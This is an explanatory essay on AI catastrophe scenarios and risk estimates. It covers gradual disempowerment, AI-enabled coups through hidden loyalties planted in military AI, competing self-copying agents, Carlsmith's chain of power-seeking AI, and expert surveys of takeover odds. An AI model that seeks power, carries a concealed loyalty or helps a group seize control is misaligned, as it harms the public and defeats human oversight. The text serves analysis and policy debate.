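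Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do if all this succeeded. In its "solved world," technology has matured and people have also solved their main political problems, so no practical task needs human effort. Most discussions cover only the loss of jobs, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy would affect leisure as well. You would have little reason to exercise if a pill kept you just as fit, or to study if a machine could give you the knowledge directly. A machine might even do much of a parent's work better than the parent could.

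Bostrom thinks such lives could still be very good. People could have great pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball into a hole only by hitting it with a club. They might also still have some purposes they didn't need to invent. If your friend wants *you* to keep a promise or honor a family tradition, a machine can't do it for you. Chess is somewhat reassuring, since millions of people still play even though engines are far better than they are. But most of those players have other things that need doing, so we can't infer from chess how people would feel if nothing did.

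William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would still leave most of the future's potential value unrealized. In one of its examples, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives would achieve on average only 10% of the value it could have. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

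MacAskill thinks a very good future is hard to achieve, because one serious moral mistake could forfeit most of the value. For example, a rich and peaceful society might mistreat billions of digital minds, much as earlier societies accepted slavery. The outcome could depend on whether people come to agree on the right values and care enough to act on them. The hope about superintelligence is similar, and in both cases recognizing the right values may not be enough to motivate action. If AI allowed a government or group to make its values permanent, later generations might be unable to correct the mistake.

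The figure of 10% depends on how we measure the best possible future. If value is proportional to the number of happy lives, a pleasant society on one planet is worth almost nothing compared with one that fills a galaxy. But if a few billion people who live well can have most of what matters, the one-planet society could already be close to the best possible. People who accept the second view have a strong reason to put survival first, and people who are unsure have a reason to avoid choices that would rule out the best future under either view.

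## What lies between the extremes, and how likely is each outcome?

Step 6 of the claim allows only two outcomes, one benign and one catastrophic. That would make sense if a single system with a single objective ended up deciding everything. But people could also lose influence gradually to many AI systems, or suddenly to a few other people who control the best ones. Or people might decide not to build such systems at all.

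### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. AI could end that dependence, which would also make these systems much harder for people to steer.

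In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the same work more cheaply, the money now paid to workers goes to the AI's owners. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up their replacement.

Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year while people's total income grows by 2%. After 30 years people are 81% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen by about 90%. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". People may live well, but most economic activity no longer serves them and they can't redirect it. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy by 5% a year, people's incomes after 30 years will buy only 42% as much of both as they did at the start. If this continues, people could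 struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy, which is "absolute disempowerment".

Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI to run its police and army would need neither. Oil states are a partial precedent, because many rulers with oil revenue have ignored their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Strong institutions might also survive AI, though Norway still needed people to work and to run the state.

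Honest AI advisers might warn people of all this, but a warning doesn't help a company that would go bankrupt if it alone kept its human staff. People would have to act together through their governments, while companies that profit from AI used their growing wealth to lobby against them. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to align each AI system with its designers' intentions. The scenario also counts against step 5, because no single system's objective decides the outcome.

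*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in spending, and either might cut off investment in AI long before people became powerless.

### Control by a small group

Seizing a country has always required many helpers, and helpers can refuse. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to know, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low, but a plot with fewer people is clearly less likely to be exposed.

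Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader could make the AI systems in the government and army loyal to him instead of to the law. Developers could hide a loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone, such as military AI that behaves normally until a critical moment. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, which is more likely if one company's self-improvement loop runs much faster than its rivals'.

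Better alignment techniques don't prevent this outcome, because it requires AI that does exactly what its controllers want. Outside inspectors might find a hidden loyalty, but the auditing experiment suggests they would need the model's weights and training data, which people planning a coup would be reluctant to hand over.

How people fared would depend on who was in charge. Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died or the army changed sides. An army of loyal machines wouldn't change sides, and AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death, so a dictatorship that relied on them might be much harder to end.

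In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralized power above 10% over five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The study's examples of catastrophic harm included a million deaths and a loss of more than $100 billion, so part of that probability may be for events from which the world would recover.

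### Hutter's society of competing agents

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter also considers a future in which no system wins, and many AI agents share a virtual world and compete for computing power. He thinks such a society would be neither heaven nor hell. Since agents could easily copy themselves, there might be very many of them, and each life might be valued less.

Competition could also change what the agents aim at. Suppose one kind puts all its resources into copying itself and grows by 10% each round, while another uses a little of its resources for what its designers wanted and grows by 9%. If they start in equal numbers, the first kind outnumbers the second by 96 to 1 after 500 rounds. Even if careful designers give their agents good objectives, those agents could end up as only about 1% of the population.

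Some optimists expect competition to keep people safe. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investor, who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He evidently doesn't count every human body being discarded for silicon as doom, since he gives that a 5% chance of happening by the same date. He argues that somebody has to pay for every data center, so the market will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. That's a reasonable argument against a single winner, but it doesn't show that people would keep a share of what the competitors win.

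### A deliberate halt

People could also deliberately slow or stop development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. *What mattered · week 47* (Way Into AI, 2026) reports that California's governor has proposed an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI, though neither is law.

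A halt would be difficult to sustain. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size but research continued, after five years a developer could get the same result with about 1/243 of the computing power. The treaty would therefore have to restrict research as well, or keep lowering its limit. Theft is another problem. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, worries that if a laboratory built a very powerful system and delayed using it, somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until their security and alignment methods improve. According to SMARTmania's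 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own.

| Outcome | Who holds control | How people fare | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Often well, but they can't steer | Early on, through governments |
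| Absolute disempowerment | Nobody in particular | They struggle to meet basic needs | Probably not |
| Rule by a small group | The group | As the group chooses | Only if the group splits or outsiders are strong enough |
| Competing AI agents | Many agents, none dominant | It depends on whether the agents respect human property | Probably not, unless people can still restrict the agents' resources |
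| Deliberate halt | People | Much as now, without the gains from stronger AI | Yes |

Some of these states might not last. If a halt has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years, and once it breaks down, all the other outcomes are possible again. Step 6 could be roughly right in the long run if every middle course eventually led to one of the extremes. But nobody has shown that this would happen, and relative disempowerment or a stable dictatorship could last a very long time.

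Whether these outcomes count as catastrophes is partly a moral question. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if people are prosperous, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might be content with it.

### Carlsmith's calculation

One way to estimate the chance of a bad outcome is to split the path to it into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, does this for the period up to 2070, and gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. In the last two columns, every probability is ten percentage points lower or higher, with the final one capped at 1.

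| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced skills | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that do | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
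| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Ten points is a modest change to any one of these guesses, and few people could confidently say that the third factor should be 0.40 and not 0.50. Raising only that factor to 0.50 increases the total to 6.4%. If we raise or lower all six by up to ten points, the highest total is about eight times the lowest.

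In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain, but keeps his original numbers for the rest, including the difficulty of alignment, would get 9.9%.

### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls this kind of estimate the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

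The stages weren't independent. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, alignment would have gone badly and people would have reacted slowly, so we should expect a worse outcome at the next step than we would expect today.

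People are also reluctant to use very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't get above 53% for all six together, however strong the evidence. A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's chain requires AI systems to seek power in ways nobody intended, so it leaves out a coup by people whose AI obeys them.

Defenders of the method reply that multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Splitting up the problem also shows where people disagree. And one can just as easily bias the estimated chance of disaster upwards by listing everything that has to go right. If survival needs six things to go well and each has an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 74%. Soares made a similar argument in 2022, that there are many separate ways to fail.

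The reply is correct about the mathematics, but the objection is about how people choose the numbers. Making the estimate both ways is a sensible check. Someone who gets 5% from the steps to disaster and 74% from the steps to safety has learned mainly that their intuitions are inconsistent.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The group received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

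The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very high figures. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

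The question covers both extinction and some of the outcomes between the extremes, such as permanent absolute disempowerment, so these are not estimates of extinction alone. It's also unclear how representative the respondents are. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to answer "at least 10%", the true share would be about 28% instead of 51%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

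Answers in the same survey seem to depend heavily on wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so most of the 56-year gap seems to come from how people interpreted the question. If wording can shift a date that much, it could easily double or halve a probability estimate.

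*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models the same risk question. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' median, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the models learned from what people had already written about the risk.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters like those in Tetlock's tournament. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

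Superforecasters have a better general record than the experts, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This makes the superforecasters' low figures for extinction less reassuring, though they could still be right about the danger despite misjudging the speed of progress.

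In late spring 2026 the institute asked a newer panel about a catastrophe of the same size. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls these panels the best attempt available. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill us all, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

### The estimates of November 2026

In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) asked Christiano how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly higher if developers went at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance of takeover once it exists.

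In three lectures he also gave that month, published in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems run the world as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. This doesn't require extinction, though he thinks many people would probably die. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% on the fastest path. He adds that all such numbers are subjective opinions, because none is based on a model or a set of past cases.

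The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts dates instead of outcomes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

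Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. In February they had moved their forecasts the other way. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they had found progress running at two thirds of the expected pace and postponed their forecast of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. They deserve credit for publishing their misses, but a forecast that changes this much in nine months could easily change again. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

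### Why the estimates differ

Many of the probabilities that people compare are for different outcomes, periods or conditions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano's 10% is for a takeover within a single year, and a constant risk at that level would add up to 65% over a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two higher figures. Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

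Researchers really do disagree on some questions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. They also disagree about how such systems would treat people, and how much it matters that today's models are mostly pleasant. These disagreements compound because the probabilities multiply. If one person thinks superintelligence is 50% likely by some date and 50% likely to turn on us if it arrives, and another says 20% and 10%, the first puts the chance of both happening at 25% and the second at 2%.

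Much of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from disagreement about how soon AI will become powerful. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debate it for weeks. The worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptical group 0.12%, and neither moved much. But when they considered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Many of the skeptics seem to have had stronger doubts about AI becoming powerful soon than about whether it could be dangerous.

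People also choose their jobs partly because of what they believe, and their jobs may then affect what they say. Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories, and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and that laboratories like them because they help with recruitment. Recruitment could explain why some employees repeat the arguments, but other employees resign over them, which it doesn't explain.

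### What the numbers can support

A rough probability can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government could cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth by delaying advanced AI, and it considered the delay itself as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk. The delay would be worthwhile if the risk was above 2.5%. Officials who believed 10% and officials who believed 50% should both agree to it, while those who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% should refuse.

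A single probability of "doom" is much less useful for choosing what to do, because a policy that makes one bad outcome less likely may make another more likely. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, isn't very worried about extinction but fears that a handful of companies will use powerful AI to weaken the public. In Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause but also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover would consider that research among the most important work to do. A government choosing between these policies would need separate estimates of how likely each outcome is and how much each policy would change that likelihood, but most surveys collect neither.
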